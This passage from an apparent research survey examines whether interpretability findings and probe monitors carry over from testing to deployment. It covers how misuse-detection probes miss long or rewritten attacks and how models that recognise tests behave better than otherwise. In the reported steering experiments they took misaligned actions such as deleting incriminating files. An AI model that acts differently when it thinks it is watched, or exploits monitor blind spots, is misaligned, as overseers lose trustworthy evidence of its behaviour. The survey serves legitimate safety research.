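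The first row of bounds above follows from the definition of a rate. Other methods derive bounds from assumptions about how the two settings can differ. One approach, used in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, is to find the lowest and highest values across all causal models that fit the diagram and the available data. The search has to be repeated for each effect.

Felekis and colleagues instead look for a single map that converts results from the source into predictions for the target under every intervention. Their example is a respiratory therapy tested in a city's hospitals and intended for a rural region where ages and air quality differ. The map adjusts only the variables whose mechanisms or background conditions may differ. If such a map reproduces the target's response to every intervention, every effect transports. But each effect may have its own transport formula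 even when no single map works for all of them.

An exact map often doesn't exist, so Felekis and colleagues' algorithm, TraCA, looks for the best approximate one. It applies to linear models with additive noise, in which every variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus a random term. The researcher specifies which variables may differ and limits how much each coefficient (η) and the noise distribution (ε) can change. TraCA then alternates between adjusting the map to reduce the prediction error and adjusting the imagined target, within those limits, to make the error as large as possible.

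The output is an interval around the map's prediction. For an average outcome, half its width is the sum of three terms:

- the amount by which the map changes the source's result
- the largest change that different coefficients could cause
- the largest change that different noise could cause.

The simplest case is Y = wX + U, where the source experiment shows that w = 1 and U averages 0. If the map leaves everything unchanged, the interval for the average of Y when X is set to x is wx ± (η|x| + ε). If η and ε are both 0.2, setting X to 1 gives an interval from 0.6 to 1.4. Setting X to 0 gives an interval from −0.2 to 0.2, because a change in w has no effect when X is 0.

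This calculation uses the declared limits instead of target data and a transport formula, so it still works when either of those is missing.

Felekis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated version of the smallest diagram in which nothing transports. The coefficient was 0.5 higher in the target than in the source. With both limits at 0.2, their sharper type of interval, designed for averages, ended at 1.72 and so missed the true value of 1.80. The interval contained the true value once they set the algorithm to assume an increase of 0.5. They acknowledge that this test was favourable, because the assumed increase exactly matched the actual one.

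They also simulated 100 targets for each of two larger models, with three and six variables, and gave the algorithm no target data. When the limits and the simulated changes were both 0.5, the sharper intervals contained every true value. When the limits were 0.2 and the changes were still 0.5, the intervals contained 61% and 89% of the true values for the two quantities in the three-variable model, and only 30% in one version of the six-variable model. Raising the limits to 1.0 in the six-variable model made the intervals too wide to be useful, at more than ten times the typical size of the quantities they were meant to bound.

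Their real dataset concerns the effect of tree cover on dissolved oxygen in Portland's streams. They tried to choose ε from observations by picking the value at which the map best matched the target stream. This gave 0.2, the smallest value tested, and the resulting sharper interval excluded the true effect at all four levels of tree cover. The actual difference between the streams was 1.165 on the same scale, and the intervals contained the true effects at the next limit tested, 2. The "true" effects came from a linear model fitted to observations, not from an experiment on the trees, so this test can't show whether the linear model was right.

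The guarantee holds if the target stays within the declared limits, but in the only real example, the limits suggested by the data were far too small. If a researcher can't justify the limits on other grounds, the precise interval depends on a guess.

Nobody has yet shown that the method works for a large network. The first obstacle is that its bounds depend on an exact formula for how a change spreads through a linear model, and networks are not linear. For example, doubling the strength of a steering vector may not double its effect.

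Another difficulty is that the general bound on how much a change in the coefficients can alter the model's behaviour can grow quickly with the number of variables, d. The bound includes the sum γ + γ² + … + γᵈ⁻¹, where γ measures how strongly the model amplifies such changes. If γ is 2, the sum is 62 for six variables and more than 8 billion for 33, and a language model has far more variables than that. The sum stays small if γ is well below 1, but no one has shown that a language model's γ would be small enough. Worst-case errors compounded in a similar way in Gross and colleagues' proofs.

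If the weights are unchanged, the researcher would instead need to state how far deployment prompts can be from test prompts, on a scale where a small distance guarantees a small change in the effect. For the streams, one number summarised the environment, so distance was easy to define. It's much less clear how to define distance for text, where adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request.

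## Checking that probes and learned features still measure the same thing

The predictions in the previous section were for prompts grouped by length, which can be measured directly. But many mechanistic findings concern variables that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a model has recognised a request as harmful. Researchers measure these variables with a readout, usually a probe or a sparse autoencoder feature, that turns activations into a number. A finding about such a variable carries over to deployment only if the readout still tracks the variable there.

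A faulty probe can make a prediction wrong even if everything else is right. Suppose that a probe flags 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones in testing, and that 10% of deployment prompts are harmful. The researcher needs this 10% for the transport formula but can observe only the share of prompts that the probe flags. If the probe works as it did in testing, it flags 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5% of prompts, and the researcher can correctly estimate the harmful share as (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 10%. But if the probe flags only half of the harmful prompts in deployment, and still 5% of the harmless ones, it flags 9.5% of all prompts, and the same calculation gives 5.3%.

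A probe may measure something different in deployment even if the model's weights are the same, because researchers fitted it on test prompts and the pattern it relies on may not hold for other prompts.

### Telling three failures apart

A readout can stop working because the activations no longer contain the information, or contain it in a different form, such as along a different direction. It can also stop working because of a fault in the rule that combines the tokens into one score, or in the threshold that turns the score into a decision, even when each token's activations are as readable as before. Researchers with some labelled deployment inputs can find the cause by changing one part of the readout at a time.

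| What the researcher changes | What it means if performance recovers |
|---|---|
| The threshold only | The scores still rank inputs correctly |
| The rule for combining tokens | Each token's activations are still readable |
| The whole readout, by retraining it | The information is present but encoded differently |

If none of these helps, the information may be gone. The order matters because retraining can also make up for a bad threshold, which would hide the cause. AUROC, the probability that a random positive input scores higher than a random negative one, offers a quick check because it doesn't depend on a threshold. If it holds steady while the error rate rises, the threshold is probably the cause.

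In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) ran the retraining test on Pi0, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. They taught it a series of tasks while replaying examples of the earlier ones. It remained good at the earlier tasks in their original scenes, but not when the lighting, camera angle or wording changed. In three of four sets of tasks, its success rate on the changed versions fell by an average of 40 to 48 percentage points as it learned later tasks.

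The researchers then used linear probes to predict the position of the object the robot was handling. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Probes fitted to the original scenes had a median R² of −1.32 on the changed scenes in the layers that combine images and text, and −3.33 in the layers that control movement. New probes fitted to the changed scenes did much better, so the activations still contained the object's position, but in a form the old probes couldn't decode. The new probes only partly recovered the position of the robot's gripper, so some information may also have been lost.

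When a retrained probe also does badly, the cause is less clear. The probe may be too simple, the labelled examples too few, or the new inputs less informative. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, separates the last possibility from a fault in the model by comparing each score with two reference points:

(R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the best score anyone could get from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best score from the whole input.

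Garg trained small transformers on sets of invented study results. To combine the results correctly, a model had to infer how much the true effect varied from study to study. Garg then changed the data so that random sampling error hid most of this variation. The probe's R² for the variation fell from 0.64 to 0.34 because the inputs had become less informative, not because the representation was damaged. The ceiling, meaning the highest R² the inputs allowed, fell from 0.76 to 0.40, and the floor stayed at zero. The probe therefore recovered 84% of what was available before the change and 85% after it.

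Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly because the data were artificial. Researchers have to estimate it for users' messages, and an estimate that is too low makes the probe look better than it is. The floor is easier to estimate and useful by itself. Garg computed floors from the input text for four well-known claims about what language models represent, including geography and truth. Some of the claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others. A probe that does no better than the floor may be picking up a surface cue that may be missing from users' messages.

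### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes an aggregation failure that Google DeepMind met when it built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check each prompt. The attacks used for training had fewer than 10,000 tokens, but Gemini accepts about a million. Adding long prompts made training 22 times as expensive, so the team wanted probes that could learn from short prompts and work on long ones.

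The simplest probe gives each token a score, w·xⱼ, and averages the scores over the whole prompt. Suppose an attack consists of 50 tokens that score +4 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. If the prompt has 100 tokens, the average is 1.5 and the probe catches the attack. If the same 50 tokens, with the same scores, are in a 900,000-token prompt full of harmless code, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses it.

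An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ).

Here yⱼ is a processed version of token j's activations, v·yⱼ is its score, and q·yⱼ determines its weight. The softmax rule gives suspicious tokens more weight, but only relative to the other tokens. If q·yⱼ is 5 for the attack's tokens and 0 for the rest, each attack token has about 148 times the weight of a harmless one. The attack has 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but less than 1% in the long one, so the average score there still falls to about −0.96.

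An alternative is to take the highest score anywhere in the prompt, which added harmless text cannot lower. But a longer prompt has more chances of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues tried several probe designs based on maximums. MultiMax gives each token several scores, takes the highest value of each score across tokens, and adds these values. The design they selected for further experiments slides a ten-token window along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and takes the highest average, so one odd token is less likely to trigger the probe. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search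 about 2,500 designs. The best ones it found also used maximums.

The probes were trained on short harmless prompts, on short and multi-turn attacks, and on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Long prompts, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories appeared only in the test. Each threshold was set using short prompts alone. The table gives error rates for some of the probes, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when it reads and classifies the prompt.

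| Method | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, softmax | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, scored with MultiMax | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| MultiMax in training and scoring | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
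| Sliding window (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The second and third rows nearly isolate the effect of the combining rule, because both use probes trained with softmax and differ only in scoring. Switching to MultiMax scoring cut the share of long attacks missed from 87.9% to zero, so the activations must still have contained readable signs of an attack. But it also raised the share of long harmless prompts flagged from zero to 44%, so changing the rule was not enough by itself. Kramár and colleagues say that softmax "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", which would mean false alarms, but in their results it missed attacks instead.

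The sliding window performed nearly as well as the probe trained on long prompts and took a small fraction of the compute to train. It is less certain how well either would do on real long attacks, because the team made the long prompts by placing a short request before, after or among the contents of code repositories. Taking a maximum suits attacks concentrated in one place, but it may work less well when the evidence is spread out, as in multi-turn attacks where the intention emerges gradually. The selected probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included some.

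The selected probe still missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, and the researchers report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. It is unclear why the probe missed these attacks. Retraining it on some rewritten attacks and testing it on others would show whether the activations contain the relevant information in a different form. That information may be missing in some cases, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the full text, missed 21% of the rewritten attacks.

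Even a readout that works equally well on every kind of prompt may need a new threshold if attacks become rarer. If one long prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the selected probe's error rates would produce about 97 correct alarms and 12,300 false ones per million long prompts. Kramár and colleagues accounted for the rarity of attacks by giving false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks when they chose thresholds. A team whose traffic contained more attacks would want a lower threshold.

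### Changed relations in uncertainty probes

Researchers also use probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 such probes on question answering and summarisation. They kept the test sets fixed and made the training data progressively less similar to them. The table shows scores for a simple probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 means the probe ranks answers by reliability as well as possible and 0 means it does no better than chance.

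| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training examples | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, from both tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, other task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, other task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The first row shows the retraining test. A probe trained on each dataset can predict correctness there, so the activations contain the information. The low scores further down therefore mean that correctness relates to the activations differently in different datasets, as Stacey and colleagues also conclude. For long answers, though, even the retrained probe scored only 0.32, so there was less information to recover.

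The choice of which layer to read can matter much more on new data than on familiar data. On familiar data, reading the top layer instead of the middle one lowered the score for short answers from 0.63 to 0.54. When the training data came from several datasets of the other task, the same change lowered the score from 0.35 to −0.14. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image models, where the final layers did worse the further the images were from the model's original training data. The probes in that study were fitted to the new images, so the final layers had apparently lost readable information, not just encoded it differently.

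The probability that Llama assigned to its own answer is a simple fallback that needs no training data. It scored 0.57 on short answers, better than almost all the probes, but it was useless on long answers, where it scored −0.01.

Labels can also cause part of an apparent failure. Stacey and colleagues mostly used an automatic factual-consistency score to decide which answers were correct. With those labels, the middle-layer probe kept 51% of its original score on short answers under the largest shift, compared with 66% when a language model judged the answers instead. Researchers who retrain a readout therefore need to check that "correct" or "harmful" means the same thing in both sets of labels.

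Some readouts keep working under a shift. In *Legible Failures* (2026), Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari gave language models a list that paired eight nouns with eight actions, followed by distracting text, and asked which action went with one of the nouns. A probe could often read the right action from the activations when the model gave the wrong one, so disagreement between the probe and the model was a sign of error. Across six models, the probe's AUROC for detecting errors averaged 0.12 higher than that of the model's confidence. When the researchers changed the vocabulary, or the style or amount of distracting text, without refitting the probe, the advantage still averaged 0.10 and was positive for every model.

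With two changes at once, the probe's advantage over the model's confidence remained for five models but turned negative for OLMoE-1B-7B, where it had been only 0.02. The task and its format stayed the same, so these shifts are milder than a move from question answering to summarisation. The advantage can also hold steady while the probe and the model's confidence both get worse. The result is good evidence that a fixed probe can still work after the wording changes, but weak evidence about a change of task. A later section covers whether probes keep working longer when they track variables that cause the behaviour.

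### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder has two parts that can fail separately. The encoder turns a list of activations into feature values, z. The decoder rebuilds the activations as Wz + b, where each column of W is the direction that one feature contributes. Monitoring a feature means reading its value in z, while ablating it or steering with it usually relies on its direction in W.

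Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied the decoder. On new inputs, the main directions along which a model's activations vary can rotate away from those the decoder learned. They measure this mismatch as a distance, Δ, between the two sets of directions, and prove that the avoidable error from describing new activations with the old directions lies between two multiples of Δ².

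Their remedy rotates the decoder towards the new directions and then refits it to the new activations, leaving the encoder unchanged. It needs about 2,000 unlabelled activation vectors and takes less than three seconds on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They tested it on later web text, financial filings and prompts designed to produce hallucinations. On the hallucination prompts, they removed the 32 most important features in GPT-2 Small and measured the normalised drop in the output's logit. Adapting the decoder increased this drop from 0.74 to 0.96, which suggests that its features captured more of what the model was using. This experiment used a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input. The gain was much smaller for a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.789 to 0.794.

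The geometric explanation is incomplete. Rotation alone reduced Δ from 7.63 to 0 but lowered the ablation score from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting alone left most of the mismatch in place but raised the score to 0.85. Matching the new directions therefore helped only when combined with refitting, and most of the improvement seems to have come from refitting.

This method also can't repair a feature used as a monitor. The encoder stays the same, so a feature that responds to the wrong inputs in deployment will keep doing so. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a feature's meaning can change even when its values don't. To check the meaning, researchers have to label deployment inputs. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, they could sample users' messages that activate it and count how many are about the bridge, then sample messages about the bridge and count how many fail to activate it.

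### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for outcomes that are slow or expensive to observe. After a heart attack, patients with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors once prescribed drugs that suppressed those heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, found that patients who took two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, died more often than patients who took a placebo, even though the drugs suppressed their irregular heartbeats.

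In the terms of the earlier biomarker diagram, the drugs had an effect on death that did not pass through the marker. Steering can mislead researchers in a similar way. If they add αv to the activations h and then measure the result with a linear probe w, the reading becomes

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v).

Adding a steering vector αv to the activations that a linear probe with weights w takes as input changes the probe's reading by α(w·v), whether or not the model behaves differently. A probe that predicted refusals well before steering may therefore no longer predict them afterwards, so researchers have to measure refusals directly.

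A marker can also fail because the population has changed. HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, estimates a patient's average blood sugar from how much sugar is attached to haemoglobin in red blood cells. In people whose red cells die early, sugar has less time to accumulate, so the test underestimates their blood sugar. Doctors can discover this by measuring blood sugar directly in some of these patients. Similarly, researchers can use labelled deployment inputs to find a probe's errors, and can then refit the probe on those inputs. Unlike blood cells, however, users who are trying to avoid detection may adapt to the test.

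### Current use in production

Kramár and colleagues' findings informed Google's deployment of misuse-detection probes in public versions of Gemini. They recommend using a probe to classify the clear cases and a language model to classify the uncertain ones. In their tests, sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower overall error than either method alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide.

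Anthropic also relies on readouts more than it did a year ago. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the company's interpretability team has stopped trying to explain networks completely and moved towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text.

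*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Anyone with the activations can compute the rebuilding error on deployment inputs without labels, so a sudden rise could serve as a warning. A low error is less informative, because training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions.

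Lindsey says the team's tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly describes many monitoring techniques as new, with effectiveness and limits that are poorly understood.

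## When the model can tell a test from real use

Safety tests often put a language model in a contrived situation, such as an inbox where it can delete evidence of its own misconduct. The ability to recognise such a situation as a test is called evaluation awareness, and a model that has it may behave differently as a result. Researchers who doubt that a finding holds for long prompts can test it on long prompts, but this kind of remedy fails when the difference comes from the test itself.

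Let A be an internal variable that is 1 when the model represents its input as a test and 0 when it doesn't. If the model acts on A, A is an effect modifier that equals 1 in testing and 0 in deployment. The input determines A, so the selection diagram stays the same, but overlap fails because the test distribution has few or no inputs where A is 0. Writing more prompts in the same way only adds inputs where A is 1.

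Suppose a model refuses a harmful request if it recognises either the harm or that it is being tested. Ablating its representation of harm would change nothing in testing, because recognising the test would still be enough to produce a refusal. A researcher could conclude that the representation didn't matter, even though every refusal in deployment depended on it.

Anthropic ran into this problem in 2025 when it tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The company said it withheld the full results because the model often mentioned that it was in a test (quoted in Willison 2025). The tests were many similar variants of three scenarios, so Anthropic expected that the model also recognised them as tests when it didn't say so.

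### Hawthorne and John Henry effects

People can also change their behaviour when they know that researchers are studying them. This is called the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone factory near Chicago. In studies there between 1924 and 1933, productivity rose in a group of workers whom managers supervised intensively for a research programme. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* covers 19 studies designed to detect it. Most found some evidence, but the studies differed so much that the reviewers could infer little about the effect's size, when it occurs or why.

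Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, describe their own trial of whether posters and pamphlets in doctors' waiting rooms increased flu vaccination. Vaccination rose in both arms, while public health data showed a decline. They suspected a Hawthorne effect, although the practices in the trial could have differed from the rest of the country in other ways.

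Suppose 40% of patients normally get vaccinated and posters raise this to 45%. If being in a trial adds 10 points in both groups, the rates become 50% and 55%. Both are too high, but the difference is still 5 points. A John Henry effect, named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill, does distort the difference. People in the control group know they are being compared with a treated group, so they try harder. If only the control group gains 10 points, the posters appear to lower vaccination by 5 points.

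Gary Saretsky used the name in 1972 when writing about an American experiment that paid private companies according to pupils' results. Pupils in the comparison classes improved more than in earlier years, but that can't show that their teachers were competing with the companies.

Trialists have two main defences. Blinding protects against John Henry effects by hiding from participants which treatment they are getting. But they still know they are in a trial, so a Hawthorne effect remains possible. Unobtrusive measurement, for instance from records that clinics keep anyway, can avoid that too.

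An ablation experiment resembles a blinded trial, because the model receives the same prompt with and without the ablation. If A adds the same amount to the score in both runs, it doesn't affect the difference between them. A still matters if it changes the effect of the ablation, as in the refusal example, or if the claim is about a level, such as how often a model misbehaves. The equivalent of unobtrusive measurement is using inputs that nobody wrote as a test.

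### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models to tell evaluations from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

Anthropic reports that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, can also largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. In Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, Anthropic found less awareness of a grader in deployment settings, which is the failure of overlap described above.

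A model can represent its situation as a test without saying so. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, researchers used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, on a long simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model. Nothing in the conversation mentioned graders, but the translations included "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The model behaved well in that conversation. In other transcripts, it represented the environment as fake and still took an unauthorised action. The researchers mostly examined transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so these cases show that unspoken awareness occurs, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

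For its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that a judge found internal awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The figure doesn't show whether those choices became better or worse, as the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

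The direction of the effect varies. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that added one line telling the model it was in a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. On a task that invited cheating, the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment, and the author calls the results very tentative.

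*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports a gap in the other direction. It compares how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable production cases. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Success shifted in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

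So a single yes-or-no variable is probably too coarse. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its written reasoning described a prompt as a test of its capabilities than when it described a test of its safety. Setting A to 0 could therefore shift behaviour in either direction, depending on which kind of test the model had recognised.

### Suppressing the representation

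Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports an attempt to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. The researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent this evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For one pair, the researchers took the activations on a sentence about an AI undergoing testing and subtracted those on a sentence about an AI talking with a user. They then steered the model away from each direction, at every token, while it worked through scenarios in which it could do something harmful.

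| Scenarios | Prompts | Mentions a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, most effective steering | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (a tempting chance to misbehave) | 100 | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 50 | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | Not stated | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not stated |

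Without steering, the model took no misaligned actions in 100 honeypot prompts, but it mentioned a test on more than 80 of them. That leaves fewer than 20 that might resemble deployment, and zero out of 20 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a misalignment rate of up to 14% on similar prompts. If all 100 could be counted, the limit would be 3%. The financial-crimes scenarios are better evidence of good behaviour, since the model rarely mentioned a test there and never misbehaved, with or without steering.

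Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness, and stressed that even the steered model did no worse than Claude Sonnet 4. This comparison is weak on the honeypots. The steered model's nine misaligned actions in 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 16%, which includes Sonnet 4's 11%.

Later cards report similar experiments. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage, apparently about Claude Opus 4.6, in which one direction (testing versus conversation) moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The other directions and the random controls had much less effect. According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, steering made Claude Mythos Preview cooperate more with misuse and harmful system prompts but had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

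### What the edit would have to achieve

Let w stand for everything about a situation, apart from A, that affects the outcome Y. The missing quantity is E[Y | A = 0, w]. The experiment instead measures

E[Y | do(h → h − αv), w],

where h is the activations on a test prompt, v is the chosen direction and α is the strength of the steering. The two are equal if v really represents A, the edit changes nothing else that matters, and the edited state resembles the model's state in real use.

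The evidence that v represents A is mixed. Steering away from any of the 14 directions made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often, but a direction could control only whether the model mentions a test, not whether it recognises one. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic found steering that model reduced its spoken awareness of tests without much reducing its unspoken awareness, at least on some measures. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also treats representing a test, mentioning it and responding to steering as separate things to measure.

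Anthropic also checked whether four of the features predicted behaviour without steering. It sampled an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 ten times on each of the 100 honeypots. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. They may play some part in the model's natural behaviour, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

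Another check is to try the direction on a new dataset, as *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) does. The paper summarizes results by how far the AUROC is from 0.5, whether above or below. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 therefore gets the same score as one with 0.9, although it ranks tests and real use the wrong way round, and steering with it could push A the wrong way.

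Anthropic's best control for side effects was to steer Sonnet 4.5 along ten random features at the same strength as the chosen features. This produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots, which is good evidence that disruption alone did not cause the increase. The control doesn't fully cover the four directions from contrasting prompts, because their strengths varied and did not match those of the random features.

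A specific edit can still change more than A. In one honeypot, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about the deletion in its output, whereas the unsteered model usually does reason about its misbehaviour there. Anthropic suggests that steering may have degraded the model's reasoning somewhat. For Opus 4.6, it also suggested that considering whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. If so, suppressing A would make the model worse at recognising harmful requests, and a higher rate of cooperation would be weak evidence of how it behaves in deployment, where that ability would be intact.

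The size of the effect also depends on the strength α. Anthropic tuned α by hand to produce the largest visible effects without making the output incoherent, so 8–9% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in deployment. It would be more informative to set α so that a separate, validated readout of A matches its average on real conversations.

Researchers can compare a steered model with its real behaviour in deployment only if they know that behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model whose deployment behaviour was known because researchers had trained it to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model towards deployment reduced the type hints, so the method moved behaviour in the right direction. But a deliberately trained habit may be easier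 to switch off than whatever links evaluation awareness to behaviour in an ordinary model.

Even a perfect edit to A does not change w. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that designs a company's security system in a test and believes the work is real. If the company then uses the model in a different cybersecurity role, its behaviour may differ, even though A was 0 in both cases.

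### Tests built from real usage

Instead of editing A, researchers can look for inputs on which it is already 0. Making artificial tests more lifelike may help, but the obvious changes may not be the right ones. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in open-weight models depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was.

OpenAI instead replays past real conversations, with privacy protections, and has a new model respond in place of the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models judged that they were being evaluated about as often in these replays as in production, unlike in traditional tests. A summary of the work, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating*, gives results for GPT-5.4. When the frequency of a kind of behaviour in production changed by at least a factor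 of 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54%, little better than chance, for prompts chosen to be challenging.

To test a mechanistic finding, researchers can run the ablation or steering on the replayed conversations. This measures the effect at the natural value of A, without requiring a direction that represents A. The replays also provide the real-use activations needed to check whether a steered test resembles deployment.

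Replays represent only recent use, though, and a more capable model may attract new users and tasks. The earlier replies in each conversation came from an older model, so the user's later messages respond to things the new model might not have written. Outsiders rarely have the logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public conversations can take their place.

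Rare situations are harder to cover. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* points out that simulating more traffic reveals more kinds of undesirable behaviour, so coverage grows with computing power. But replayed conversations can't include situations that have never occurred, such as a model's first chance to sabotage a project that matters. Researchers have to construct those situations, and the more extreme they are, the more likely a model is to recognise them as tests.

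## Testing whether a mechanistic account predicts behaviour on new inputs

The most direct test of a mechanistic account is to use it to predict what a model will do on inputs outside the test distribution, and then run the model on them. Interpretability researchers rarely do this, and the experiments so far have used small models or narrow tasks.

### Simplified models that stop matching the original

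Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers to choose the right closing bracket in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To see how a model decides which earlier bracket to attend to, researchers often compress the vectors that determine attention into a few dimensions and plot them. Friedman and colleagues put the compressed vectors back into the model and checked whether its predictions changed.

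On strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, four dimensions were enough for the simplified model to agree with the original almost 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified model would have underestimated the original.

A different simplification, which gave all the attention to the highest-scoring bracket, matched the original model on new patterns. On deeper nesting it erred in the other direction, doing slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. Passing a test on one kind of new input therefore doesn't guarantee passing on another.

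The compression keeps the directions along which 1,000 training strings vary most. These directions captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but missed finer distinctions the model needed on harder strings. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the compression to more varied strings might narrow the gap, but that it could still miss features the model represents weakly.

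They found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict Java code. When they simplified one attention head, which seemed to copy words from earlier in the code, the model's predictions for repeated words matched the original model's 75% of the time in Java, but as little as 61% of the time in other programming languages. More deeply nested Java caused no visible gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the next bracket.

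### Counterfactual simulation

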